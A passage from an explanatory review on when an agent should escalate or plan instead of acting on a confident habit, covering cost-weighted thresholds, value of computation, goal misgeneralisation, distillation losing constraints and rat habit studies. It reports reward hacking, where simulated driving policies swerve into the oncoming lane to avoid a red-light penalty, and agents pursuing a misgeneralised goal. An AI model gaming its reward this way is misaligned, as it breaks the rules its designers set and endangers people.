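Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same condition for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one. At the end of its reasoning, the small model should hand over if its probability of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the larger model's probability of being right, γ is the penalty for handing over and L is the loss from a wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that the most uncertain cases are not always the ones to hand over. An agent should ask an expert when acting alone is likely to do more harm than the expert's mistakes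 and the burden of asking combined. Timing also matters because an agent that waits for more evidence may take a step it cannot undo, so the robot has to apply the rule before its wheels cross the line.

Suppose a violation in the forklift lane costs 10,000 and a plan costs 1, in any common unit. With a perfect planner, the robot should plan whenever the probability of a violation is above 1/10,000, or 0.01%. If the policy is 99.9% sure that its action is safe, and is right to be that sure, the remaining 0.1% chance of a violation has an expected cost of 10, ten times the cost of a plan. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses the rule as the lowest confidence at which an agent should act, 1 − (cost of asking a person)/(cost of an error). With the costs above, that threshold is 0.9999. The agents with confidence ratings described earlier act at 0.85, or at 0.95 for research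 tasks.

The limit is this strict because of the costs, and it shouldn't apply everywhere. In an empty aisle, where a wrong move might cost 2, the robot should plan only if the probability of a wrong move is above 50%. A single threshold for the whole warehouse would be far too lax for the lane or far too strict for the aisle. Chow's simple case avoids this problem because every error costs the same, so the probability of error is enough to make the decision. Shaikh also assumes one value of L for all tasks. An uncertainty trigger relies on the same assumption and also substitutes disagreement for the probability of error.

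Franc and colleagues consider such a substitute good enough, or "proper", if it ranks inputs in the same order as their expected loss. Suppose the spilled carton has a disagreement score of 0.4, a 5% chance of a wrong move and a loss of 2 if that happens. Its expected loss is 0.1, less than the penalty for planning. At the lane the score is only 0.007, but even a 0.1% chance of a violation gives an expected loss of 10. The robot should therefore plan only at the lane. No threshold on disagreement can achieve this, because any threshold low enough to trigger planning at the lane also triggers it at the carton.

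Language-model researchers have begun to state explicitly how bad a mistake is. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests instruct a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For t = 0.9999 the penalty is 9,999 points, almost the ratio of losses at the forklift lane. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for building in a fixed attitude to risk that can't adapt to a particular user's needs. Its own method trains models to change their decisions when the stated target changes. In both proposals, the model's confidence is one input and the stakes, specified by someone outside the model, are another.

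The cost-based rule may save less time than designers hope. If every violation in the warehouse cost 10,000, the average familiar decision, with its 0.5% risk, would have an expected cost of 50. The robot ought to plan every time unless it could tell the risky familiar decisions from the harmless ones. The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. Errors in the probabilities matter more when the stakes are high. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant overestimate of confidence lowers the effective threshold by the same amount. If the policy overstates its confidence by a tenth of a percentage point, a threshold of 99.99% behaves like one of 99.89%, and the robot accepts risks of up to 0.11%, eleven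 times the proper limit of 0.01%.

### Why the value of computation can come out as zero

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss an agent expects, given its beliefs, when it takes the action that looks best to it. If the loss is the squared distance between a prediction and the truth, this uncertainty is the variance. Two agents with the same beliefs but different losses should therefore measure their uncertainty differently. Variance suits a robot if the harm from an error is proportional to the square of the error, with the same constant in every situation. This isn't true at the forklift lane, where small differences in speed hardly matter compared with whether the robot stops.

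A measure of this kind would account for stakes but would still depend on the agent's beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an action can be optimal under those beliefs and still turn out badly, because optimality in this sense "says nothing at all about how well our beliefs match reality".

The best-known theory of when to think has the same dependence. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from their book *Do the Right Thing*, gives the basic formula. The agent has a default action α, the best it has found so far, and after a computation S it would choose α_S. The value of the computation is

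V(S) = [U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

where U is utility and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that S takes. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, repeats this until no computation has a positive value, and then acts. Thinking is worthwhile only if it could change the action and if the improvement would be worth more than the delay. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same stopping rule to the reasoning of language models.

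This theory accounts for stakes correctly when the robot's beliefs are sound. Suppose the robot correctly believes that crossing carries a 0.1% risk of a violation with a penalty of 10,000. Planning that would reveal the danger then has an expected benefit of about 10 and a penalty of 1. The value of computation is about 9, so the robot plans even though it is 99.9% sure of its default action, whereas a rule that triggers planning only when uncertainty is high would have let it cross without planning.

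An agent doesn't know U(α_S) before it has done the computation, so it has to estimate the benefit from what it already believes. Suppose the robot relies on the policy's estimate that the chance of a violation is one in a million. It would then expect planning to prevent a loss of at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01, which is a hundredth of the utility that planning uses up. If the true chance is the 0.5% of our familiar decisions, planning would prevent an expected loss of 50, which is fifty times the utility it uses up. The robot still skips planning, and given its beliefs, that choice is rational.

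A cleverer way of scheduling computations would not help. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove a limit on how much an optimal agent computes. If each computation costs c, the expected number of computations N satisfies

E[N] ≤ (1/c) × (E[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ)

Here Uᵢ is the true utility of action i, and μᵢ is its expected utility under present beliefs. The bracketed term is the value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns every utility before choosing. For the robot this is about 0.01, and c is 1, so N can average at most 0.01. Starting with even one computation would make the average at least 1, so the optimal robot does none. This happens because the expectations in the formula come from the robot's own mistaken model.

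A common shortcut causes a separate problem even when the agent's beliefs are right. Russell and Wefald assumed, to simplify the calculation, that the agent will act after at most one more computation. Hay and colleagues point out that this makes an agent stop computing too early, since it may take several computations to change which action it chooses. If the robot needs three simulated steps to find that its route enters the lane, the first step appears worthless because it doesn't change the robot's choice.

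Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, build this kind of calculation into a model of how animals divide control between habit and planning. The habit system stores a probability distribution for the value of each action. The model uses these distributions to compute the value of learning an action's true value, x. If the action with the highest average value, Q₁, turns out to be worth less than the second-best action's average, Q₂, the animal gains Q₂ − x by switching. If another action turns out to be worth more than Q₁, the animal gains x − Q₁ by switching to it. Otherwise the gain is zero, because the choice would not change. The model averages the gain over the habit system's distribution for that action, and the animal plans if the result exceeds the reward it could earn in the time planning takes. Keramati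 and colleagues emphasise that the planner has no part in this calculation.

Suppose the robot's habit system assigns rolling on a value of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and stopping a value of 8. If the distribution is bell-shaped, this calculation puts the value of planning at about four millionths of a unit, because stopping would be better only if the value of rolling on were more than four standard deviations below its average. The result would be the same if rolling on were in fact disastrous.

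Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. When a change affects only the planner's information, as when a person is given a spoken instruction, the habit system's stored values stay the same, and so does the estimated benefit of planning. A new guardrail is this kind of change. If the site manager adds a rule to the planner's cost function, the planner could prevent a violation that it couldn't prevent before, but the calculation that decides whether to call the planner still has the same inputs.

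### Residual risk, mistaken belief and missing weight

A confident violation can happen for three different reasons, and the remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A policy's confidence can be justified and still not be high enough, a problem called residual risk. Suppose a robot correctly assigns a 99.9% probability to its action being safe. It will still break the rule on about one crossing in a thousand. The fault is in the trigger, which compares 99.9% with a limit that ignores how much harm a violation would do. Chow's rule corrects this once someone specifies that harm.

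The belief may instead be mistaken, like the one-in-a-million estimate. Taking the harm into account would then make the robot plan only if its designers treated a violation as more than a million times as bad as the effort of planning, and the robot would then also plan in many situations where the danger really is tiny. The belief itself has to change, through new data or perhaps through calibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. Shaikh proves a bound on the excess cost of handing over at the wrong times. The bound depends on how well calibrated the model's estimate of its own success is, and Shaikh concludes that confident errors are what limit such a system.

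In the remaining case, the robot correctly predicts that it will cross the line without stopping, but its objective doesn't penalize violating this guardrail. The probability is 1 and the penalty is 0, so their product is 0. More data and better calibration would only make the robot more certain of a fact that has no influence on its choice. Labiosa and Hanna's time-only objective has this form, and calling a planner that shares it wouldn't help. Someone has to add the guardrail both to the planner's objective and to the calculation that decides when to call the planner.

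Experiments with language models suggest that a model's belief about its own accuracy is separate from the weight it gives to errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict decisions that people had made, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and passing the case to a person. They estimated how accurate each model took itself to be and how accurate it had to be before it would usually act. On average the models were right 75% to 80% of the time, while their estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%. The accuracy at which a model passed half its cases to a person ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would have passed along most cases even if they were certain to be right. Neither property predicted the other. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but cautious, and GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy but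 acted readily.

The same experiments show that an agent can learn to weigh the consequences of an error before it can judge how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work out the expected loss from an error step by step. When the prompt included the accuracy of the prediction, the model made the right choice essentially every time, including on a kind of decision not seen in training. When the prompt left the accuracy out, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

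In a real robot the causes will often overlap, because a policy that was never penalised in training for crossing the line may also never have learned which actions break the rule. A plain reactive policy may not represent violations at all, since it only outputs a wheel command. Engineers can still separate the causes by training a second model to predict violations and comparing its predictions with what happens. If it correctly predicts the violations the robot commits, the fault is in the costs or in how the trigger uses them. If it predicts safe crossings where the log shows violations, the fault is in the belief about which actions break the rule.

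## How does a policy learn to break a rule without hesitation?

The warehouse robot could have learned to cross the forklift lane without stopping in at least six ways. Its training examples or reward may have included the violation, or the rule may have changed after training. Distillation may have failed to preserve the stopping behaviour, or the policy may ignore the cues that should make it stop. Frequent crossings can make the lane look familiar even if nobody has checked them, and a penalty on uncertainty can steer the robot towards the lane. Experiments support the explanations involving faulty training, changed rules, distillation and ignored features, although few measured how uncertain the policy was when it went wrong. The effects of repetition and uncertainty penalties on guardrails are largely inferred.

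### Training that includes the violation

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour. If nearly all the recorded drivers roll through a stop sign, more examples only make the predictions of an ensemble's networks agree more closely on rolling through.

InsideEVs reported that in a 2023 demonstration of Tesla's driver-assistance software, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted marker without stopping. Elon Musk said this version had almost none of the previous version's 300,000 lines of hand-written control code. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla engineer, cited company data showing that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, and Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. A network that copied such drivers would probably roll through too, though one demonstration can't show that the training examples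 caused the car to do so.

Tesla's earlier rolling stops looked much the same, but engineers had designed them, so they are a good example of a smooth violation but not evidence about what policies learn. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function that let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car was already moving below that speed, every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car stopped completely. The cars therefore broke the rule only when everything looked ordinary, which is when an uncertainty trigger would be least likely to fire. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the function and knew of no crashes caused by it. A year later it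 recalled all 362,758 vehicles with its "Full Self-Driving" software, and the faults listed by Fortune (2023) again included not coming to a complete stop.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to break a rule without seeing any examples of the violation, if the reward doesn't penalise it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies by self-play, in which many simulated cars share the road and one policy controls them all, learning by trial and error. Their map of Tartu, Estonia, marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line. Because yield signs are far more common there, the researchers gave no penalty for crossing the line. They then tested the policies in CARLA, a driving simulator that counts stop-sign violations, and found many.

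In recordings of 117 of these violations, 62% involved no other vehicle that the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign rather than at it. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had mostly learned to stop for traffic rather than for signs.

The same policies ran red lights even though the reward did penalise that. A car lost up to 1 point for crossing a red stop line, as much as it earned by reaching four waypoints. But the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so a car could avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and around the end of the line. This is reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. In most of the others, the light changed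 after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not penalise.

A loophole in the reward doesn't always lead to reward hacking. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, an earlier system called Gigaflow had a similar reward for traffic lights. Yet it ran very few red lights, and they have no explanation for the difference. They also did not measure uncertainty. The policy that used the oncoming lane had trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving, so we can infer that it was probably confident in the manoeuvre, but they did not test this.

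### A rule that changes after training

A policy that has finished training gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Suppose the warehouse let robots roll through the forklift lane until March, when the manager required a full stop after a near miss. If the manager announces the rule by email, the camera images don't change, so the robot's speed stays at 1.5 metres per second and its disagreement score at 0.007. A new sign might raise the score because it changes the image, but the robot still wouldn't have learned what the sign means.

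Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, studied it in fraud detection, where the bank may not learn for weeks or months whether a payment was fraudulent. He introduced controlled changes into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and ran monitors that work without knowing the outcomes. They detected every case in which the inputs changed, including those where the correct answers changed too. When only the correct answers changed, they detected nothing. No monitor of this kind could detect such a change, because it receives the same data before and after. The experiment used a classifier, but the argument also applies to a policy that acts.

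*CRAFT* (2026) describes a robot agent with a milder form of the problem. The agent stores past decisions in a memory and reuses them, and in some versions it can also ask questions. After an unannounced rule change, it relied on memories made under the old rule. In a test with repeated situations and no questions allowed, its average utility after the change was 0.298, compared with 0.317 for a simpler memory that looks up similar past cases. Its advantage was largest in new situations, where it had no outdated memories to reuse and beat the simpler memory by 0.167 when both could ask questions.

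The loss in repeated situations was small, and when agents with either memory could ask questions, the difference was too close to zero to interpret. A rule for detecting outdated memories recovered 0.027 of utility on average. Some actions satisfied both the old and new rules, so an agent could succeed after the change without learning the new one.

### Distillation and rare constraints

Distillation usually minimises the average loss over all the training examples, so rare situations get little weight. Suppose the warehouse robot's training set has 10,000 steps. In 20 of them the robot is at the painted line and the planner chooses a speed of 0. In the other 9,980 the planner chooses 1.5 metres per second. The loss is the squared difference in speed.

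One policy copies the planner exactly everywhere else but rolls over the line at 1.5. Another always stops at the line but is 0.1 too slow everywhere else. Their average losses are

rolls over the line: (20 × 1.5²) / 10,000 = 0.0045

stops at the line: (9,980 × 0.1²) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0100

The policy that never stops has less than half the loss of the policy that always stops. A large enough network with enough training could copy the planner in both places, so the low weight matters when the network has to accept one error to reduce the other. Giving each step at the line about 2.3 times the weight would be enough to reverse the ranking here.

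Adding the constraint to the loss may not be enough. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) trains a network to copy a predictive controller and adds penalty terms for actions outside the safe bounds. One term is the average squared amount by which actions exceed a bound. If the highest safe speed at the line is 0, this term adds another 0.0045 to the loss of the policy that rolls over the line. The total is 0.0090, still less than 0.0100, because the penalty is also an average over all 10,000 steps. A larger weight on the penalty would fix this example. In the paper, the penalty terms only encourage compliance, and a safety filter on the network's output guarantees it.

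Real driving data have the same imbalance. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found hard braking in only about 1.5% of their dataset's frames. They gave rare braking and starting manoeuvres up to 15 times the normal weight, and also trained the model to predict the traffic light's state and the stop line's position. Cases where the predicted path crossed the line at a red light and the real driver stayed behind it fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

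The gain is small, and the extra predictions alone also brought the figure to 6.8%. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues did not measure red-light crossings with reweighting alone, gave no error margins, and compared predicted paths with recordings instead of letting the model drive. Rarity may therefore explain only a small part of these errors.

In *SD-DPC*, Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026) give the clearest evidence that distillation can lose a constraint. In one of their tasks, a point has to reach a target without entering a circular obstacle. They trained a small neural network with a penalty for entering the obstacle, and it stayed out in all 500 tests. They then fitted a twelve-term formula to the network's actions, without the penalty. This distilled policy entered the obstacle in 60.8% of the tests.

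The formula was complex enough for the task. When Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa kept the same twelve terms but changed the training objective, so that the terms were trained directly, with the penalty and on whole simulated runs, the resulting policy entered the obstacle in only one of 500 tests, and then barely.

Small errors mattered so much because the teacher's nearly optimal route passed the obstacle at a distance of only about 0.02. On the states that the teacher visited, the distilled policy's action differed from the teacher's by up to 0.08, so a single error in the wrong direction could use up the whole margin. Such errors also took the policy to states that the teacher had never visited, where the difference grew to as much as 0.35. An uncertainty trigger might have caught some of those states, since they were outside the training data, but nobody tested one. The experiment therefore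 shows that violations occurred after distillation, but only suggests that the policy would have low uncertainty during some of them.

In the other two tasks, the distilled policies broke no constraint in any test, though they performed worse than policies trained directly. Distillation can also work well in driving. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) used DAgger, which addresses the drift into unfamiliar states by letting the student policy act and having the teacher supply the correct action for each state the student reaches. The student of a large driving policy had failure rates of 0.050 and 0.040 on two benchmarks, almost the same as its teacher's 0.052 and 0.039. The student of a smaller policy had a somewhat higher failure rate than its teacher on one benchmark, 0.205 against 0.181.

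Students with built-in constraints did even better. With the small policy, their failure rate on CARLA was 0.180, compared with the teacher's 0.245, mostly because they drove off the road less often. Unlike an ordinary distilled policy, these students still apply the constraints each time they choose an action.

### A feature that the policy ignores

A policy can't obey a rule if it has no information about when the rule applies. It may also have that information and not use it, because something simpler predicted the reward just as well during training.

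The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

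Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The difference could easily arise because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and often came across the coin on its way.

Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training, with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels, greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share may or may not be enough. Suppose a mouse can score between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99.5% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. If training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average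 score, it can end with this policy, even though the mouse ignores the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies in three simulated games. In two of them, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. They got better results with methods that train more often on levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the game with cheese in the corner, all these methods worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. However, the methods depend on a reward that is correct in those rare levels and on training that can reach them. In the painted line example, someone must penalise the robot for failing to stop.

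In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help when uncertain would improve the performance of a CoinRun agent that had trained with the coin at the far right. The agent could request an action from an expert agent that had trained on levels where the coin had been moved. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, based on the probabilities or raw scores that the agent assigned to its possible moves, and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

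Any amount of help was better than none, but the agent mostly asked for it at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures to decide when to ask. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests often come early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

To find the reason, they trained a separate policy, directly on the test levels, to decide when the agent should ask. When this policy received the game's image, it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. When it received only the agent's internal representation of the image, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to rely on nearby ledges instead. The agent's representation apparently didn't include the coin. A person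 would find the moved coin unusual, but to the agent the level looked much like any other. Missing a coin harms nobody and breaks no guardrail, but this is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a confident violation.

The self-play driving policies of Sisask and colleagues may have the same fault. To test whether the policy used the stop lines at intersections, they created 63 scenarios in which two cars would collide if neither slowed down, with a stop line in front of one of them. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though the stop line was in front of the other car. Hiding the lines from the policy changed which car gave way in only one scenario, so they found no evidence that the policy used them. Even if it had, it couldn't have distinguished stop signs from yield signs, because the map combines the two. An ensemble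 trained on the same data could share this fault.

### Repetition without checking

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems sometimes encourage an agent to explore by giving it a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. A common choice is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state so far. The bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth, which a robot that crosses the forklift lane 50 times a day reaches in 200 days. If a trigger used this bonus to measure novelty, it would call the planner on the first few crossings and then stop calling it.

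The formula has a good statistical basis. The error in an average of n independent measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a robot that records how long each crossing takes becomes more certain about crossing times. But unless someone records whether each crossing broke the rule, the robot has 10,000 measurements of time and none of compliance. A designer could separately count the crossings that someone has checked for compliance. If a supervisor checks one in a hundred, that count is 100 and the corresponding score is 0.1.

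Even complete checking may leave too much doubt when the stakes are high. Suppose a supervisor checks all 10,000 crossings and finds no violation. If the true rate were 0.03%, the chance of finding none would still be about 5%. The supervisor therefore can't confidently rule out that rate, which is three times the 0.01% limit in the earlier example with a loss of 10,000.

This account rests on arithmetic and inference, since none of the experiments described here tracked novelty and broken rules together over thousands of visits. Some evidence supports parts of the mechanism. When Labiosa and Hanna trained their policy and trigger together, disagreement fell until planning stopped, and animals also rely more on habit after long training. A robot that retrains on its own unchecked crossings would probably also stop planning, because training would make its networks agree on what it already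 does.

### Penalties that favour familiar ground

An uncertainty score can also influence where a system goes. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, built a planner that avoids states its world model knows little about. It uses an ensemble of world models and scores each candidate sequence of actions as

R = (sum of predicted rewards) − βω

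where ω measures how much the models' predictions vary and β sets the size of the penalty. This helps protect a planner from errors in its own model, since a plan that looks excellent in unfamiliar territory may look that way only because the predictions are wrong.

Radic Webster and Flach tested their penalty on unfamiliar states with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They removed every case in which the pole leaned more than six degrees to one side from the training data. The penalty reduced the time the system spent in those states but also lowered its reward. They define unsafe states as those where the agent lacks knowledge, so they count steps outside the training data as unsafe. But leaning that far to one side is no more dangerous than leaning equally far to the other, which the data still covered. The system avoided one side because it had no data there, so the experiment shows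 that the penalty favours familiar states, but not that those states are safer.

In the warehouse the two could come apart. Suppose the usual route through the forklift lane takes 20 seconds and has an ω of 0.01. A newly opened aisle avoids the lane and takes 18 seconds, but the robot has never used it and its ω is 1. With a reward of minus one point per second and β = 5, the scores are

usual route: −20 − 5 × 0.01 = −20.05

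new aisle: −18 − 5 × 1 = −23

The penalty makes the robot take the lane instead of the new aisle, which is faster and has no forklifts. A penalty for calling the planner could have a similar effect if the robot also learned its routes under that penalty, because it would then favor routes that don't set off the trigger. Neither effect on guardrails has been tested in these experiments, and in many places the familiar route is safer. In this example, a guardrail term that penalized the lane route by more than about 3 points would send the robot back to the new aisle, while a larger β would only make the robot favor the lane more strongly.

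## What do animal habits show about giving control to the more certain system?

In 2005, neuroscientists proposed a rule much like an uncertainty trigger to explain why well-trained animals keep working for rewards they no longer want. The experiments behind it used rats, and similar experiments with people have given much less consistent results.

### The rat at the lever

In the standard test for a habit, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray, where it finds a pellet. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets unwanted (devaluation), either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it lithium chloride with the pellets, which makes it feel sick. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. They withhold pellets during this test because the rat could learn from eating them that pressing was no longer worthwhile. The rat can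 then cut back only by connecting the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their new worth.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) credit Adams and Dickinson with developing the test. After moderate training, a rat presses a lever less for food it no longer wants, but after extensive training it keeps pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

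Daw, Niv and Dayan review two exceptions in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). When rats can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, they remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the food tray, the last action before the rats get the food, also stays sensitive. The evidence for this second exception is weaker, because the effect in the cited experiment was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

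Brain damage can shift control toward either system. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, keep pressing for the devalued food even after moderate training. Damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex makes overtrained rats sensitive again. Those rats must still have known that the lever led to food they didn't want, although that knowledge had stopped controlling what they did.

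### Two controllers and two variances

Daw and colleagues explain these results with two controllers that estimate the same quantity. Q(s, a) is the probability of eventually getting a reward after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. In a final state it equals R(s), the probability of a reward there. In any earlier state,

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, the sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each.

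The first controller, tree search, is a planner that learns T and R from experience. It computes Q when needed by following the possible sequences of actions to their ends. The second, the cache, stores a value for each action in each state and looks it up. It learns by adjusting each stored value to agree with the stored value of the state that came next. The cache therefore has a value for pressing the lever but no record that the value came from pellets.

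Both controllers are Bayesian, which means that each produces a probability distribution for Q instead of a single estimate. The mean of the distribution is the controller's best guess and the variance is its uncertainty. For each action, the model compares the two variances:

if Var_tree(s, a) < Var_cache(s, a), use the tree's mean; otherwise use the cache's mean

It then chooses an action at random, with probability proportional to e^(βQ), so actions with higher values are more likely. The constant β sets how strongly the model favours the action with the highest value.

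The variances differ because the controllers learn and compute differently. One reward immediately changes the tree's estimates for every step that led to it, whereas the cache updates its estimates one step back at a time, so the tree needs less experience. But searching a large tree requires shortcuts, such as skipping branches, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds almost none. Both controllers also discount old observations because the task might change without warning, so neither variance falls to zero.

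In the simulations, the tree-search controller and the cache controller started out equally uncertain, but tree search soon became more certain. It remained more certain about entering the tray, which is one step from the food. Pressing the lever requires an extra step of search, which adds error, so after long training the cache was more certain about that action. The cache then controlled the lever, and devaluing the food no longer reduced pressing. When a lever and a chain produced different foods, the same amount of experience had to cover more states and actions. The cache never became the more certain controller, so devaluation still reduced responding.

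The model matches the pattern in rats, including both exceptions, but Daw and colleagues built it to explain results they already had. They also did not try to fit the rats' response rates precisely, and nobody measured a variance in the rats' brains.

### What the comparison leaves out

Suppose that after long training both controllers value the lever press at 0.8, with a variance of 0.012 for the tree and 0.008 for the cache. The rat then learns that the food makes it sick, so the tree's value falls to 0 while the cache's stays at 0.8. If the variances don't change, the model still uses the cache's value, and the rat presses the lever. The tree's value is correct, but the model chooses between the controllers by comparing only their variances, not the values they predict.

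Daw and colleagues point out that cached values do not respond "even to known changes in outcome value". These values change only when the animal performs the action and gets the outcome again.

Devaluation can affect the comparison indirectly. When a rat tastes the food again, the tree gains evidence about the food's worth, so its variance may fall below the cache's. Daw and colleagues suggest that this is why some rats adjust their behaviour only after eating the devalued food. However, the variance would also fall if the food turned out to be as good as ever, so the tree regains control because it has more evidence, whether or not the food has lost value.

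Daw and colleagues also separate uncertainty from risk, which arises when rewards are random, even if their probabilities are known. If a lever gives a reward half the time and the controller has learned this precisely, the lever's value is risky but not uncertain. This is close to the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge. Neither risk nor uncertainty, as defined here, covers how much is at stake. Every reward in the model is 0 or 1, so poison can't be scored lower than an empty tray.

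They nevertheless regard the arbitration as rational. Both controllers pursue the same reward, and each takes over where its estimates should be more accurate, whereas some economists describe an impulsive system that interferes with a sensible one. The rule is reasonable in ordinary life, because an animal that works for bad food usually ends up eating it, and the cache then learns. The experimenters block this correction by withholding the food. Similarly, when a lane is nearly always empty, the robot gets no sign that it should have stopped.

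### Counting the cost of time

Keramati and colleagues' model compares the habit system's estimate of what planning would gain with the reward the animal would lose by taking time to plan. It calculates that loss by multiplying the planning time by the animal's recent average rate of reward.

Keramati and colleagues gave simulated agents either 40 or 240 training trials, then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1. After 40 trials the agents were still planning, and their probability of pressing the lever dropped at once to 50%. Planning stopped after about 100 trials, so agents with 240 trials kept pressing at first. They changed later, for reasons unrelated to the food's new value. The test supplied no food, so the average reward fell, and agents gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of the two available actions also drew closer together, which raised the estimated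 benefit of planning. An agent that kept earning its usual reward would not have been prompted to plan in this way. The warehouse robot is in that position if every unsafe crossing still gets the bins to the packing table on time.

The model fits an old observation that rats pause at a junction in a maze and look each way before choosing, and do so less after long training. Keramati and colleagues predict that two foods of equal worth keep an animal planning because the best choice remains in doubt, while two foods of clearly different worth let a habit form. Experimenters could test this prediction against the 2005 model of Daw and colleagues, in which the relative worth of the foods does not affect which controller directs behavior.

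Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, looked for a measure of this kind in the human brain. They proposed that each system's share of control depends on its reliability, meaning how small its recent prediction errors were. In brain scans, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked reliability. In a later scanning study, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, activity there was most closely associated with the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time.

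These scans make it more plausible that the brain keeps something like a running score of each system's accuracy, but a correlation can't establish that the area uses the score to shift control between them. Like the variance, the score also leaves out any effect that the system never predicts, so a habit system that correctly predicts a reward counts as reliable even if the action has other effects.

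### Do people plan more when more is at stake?

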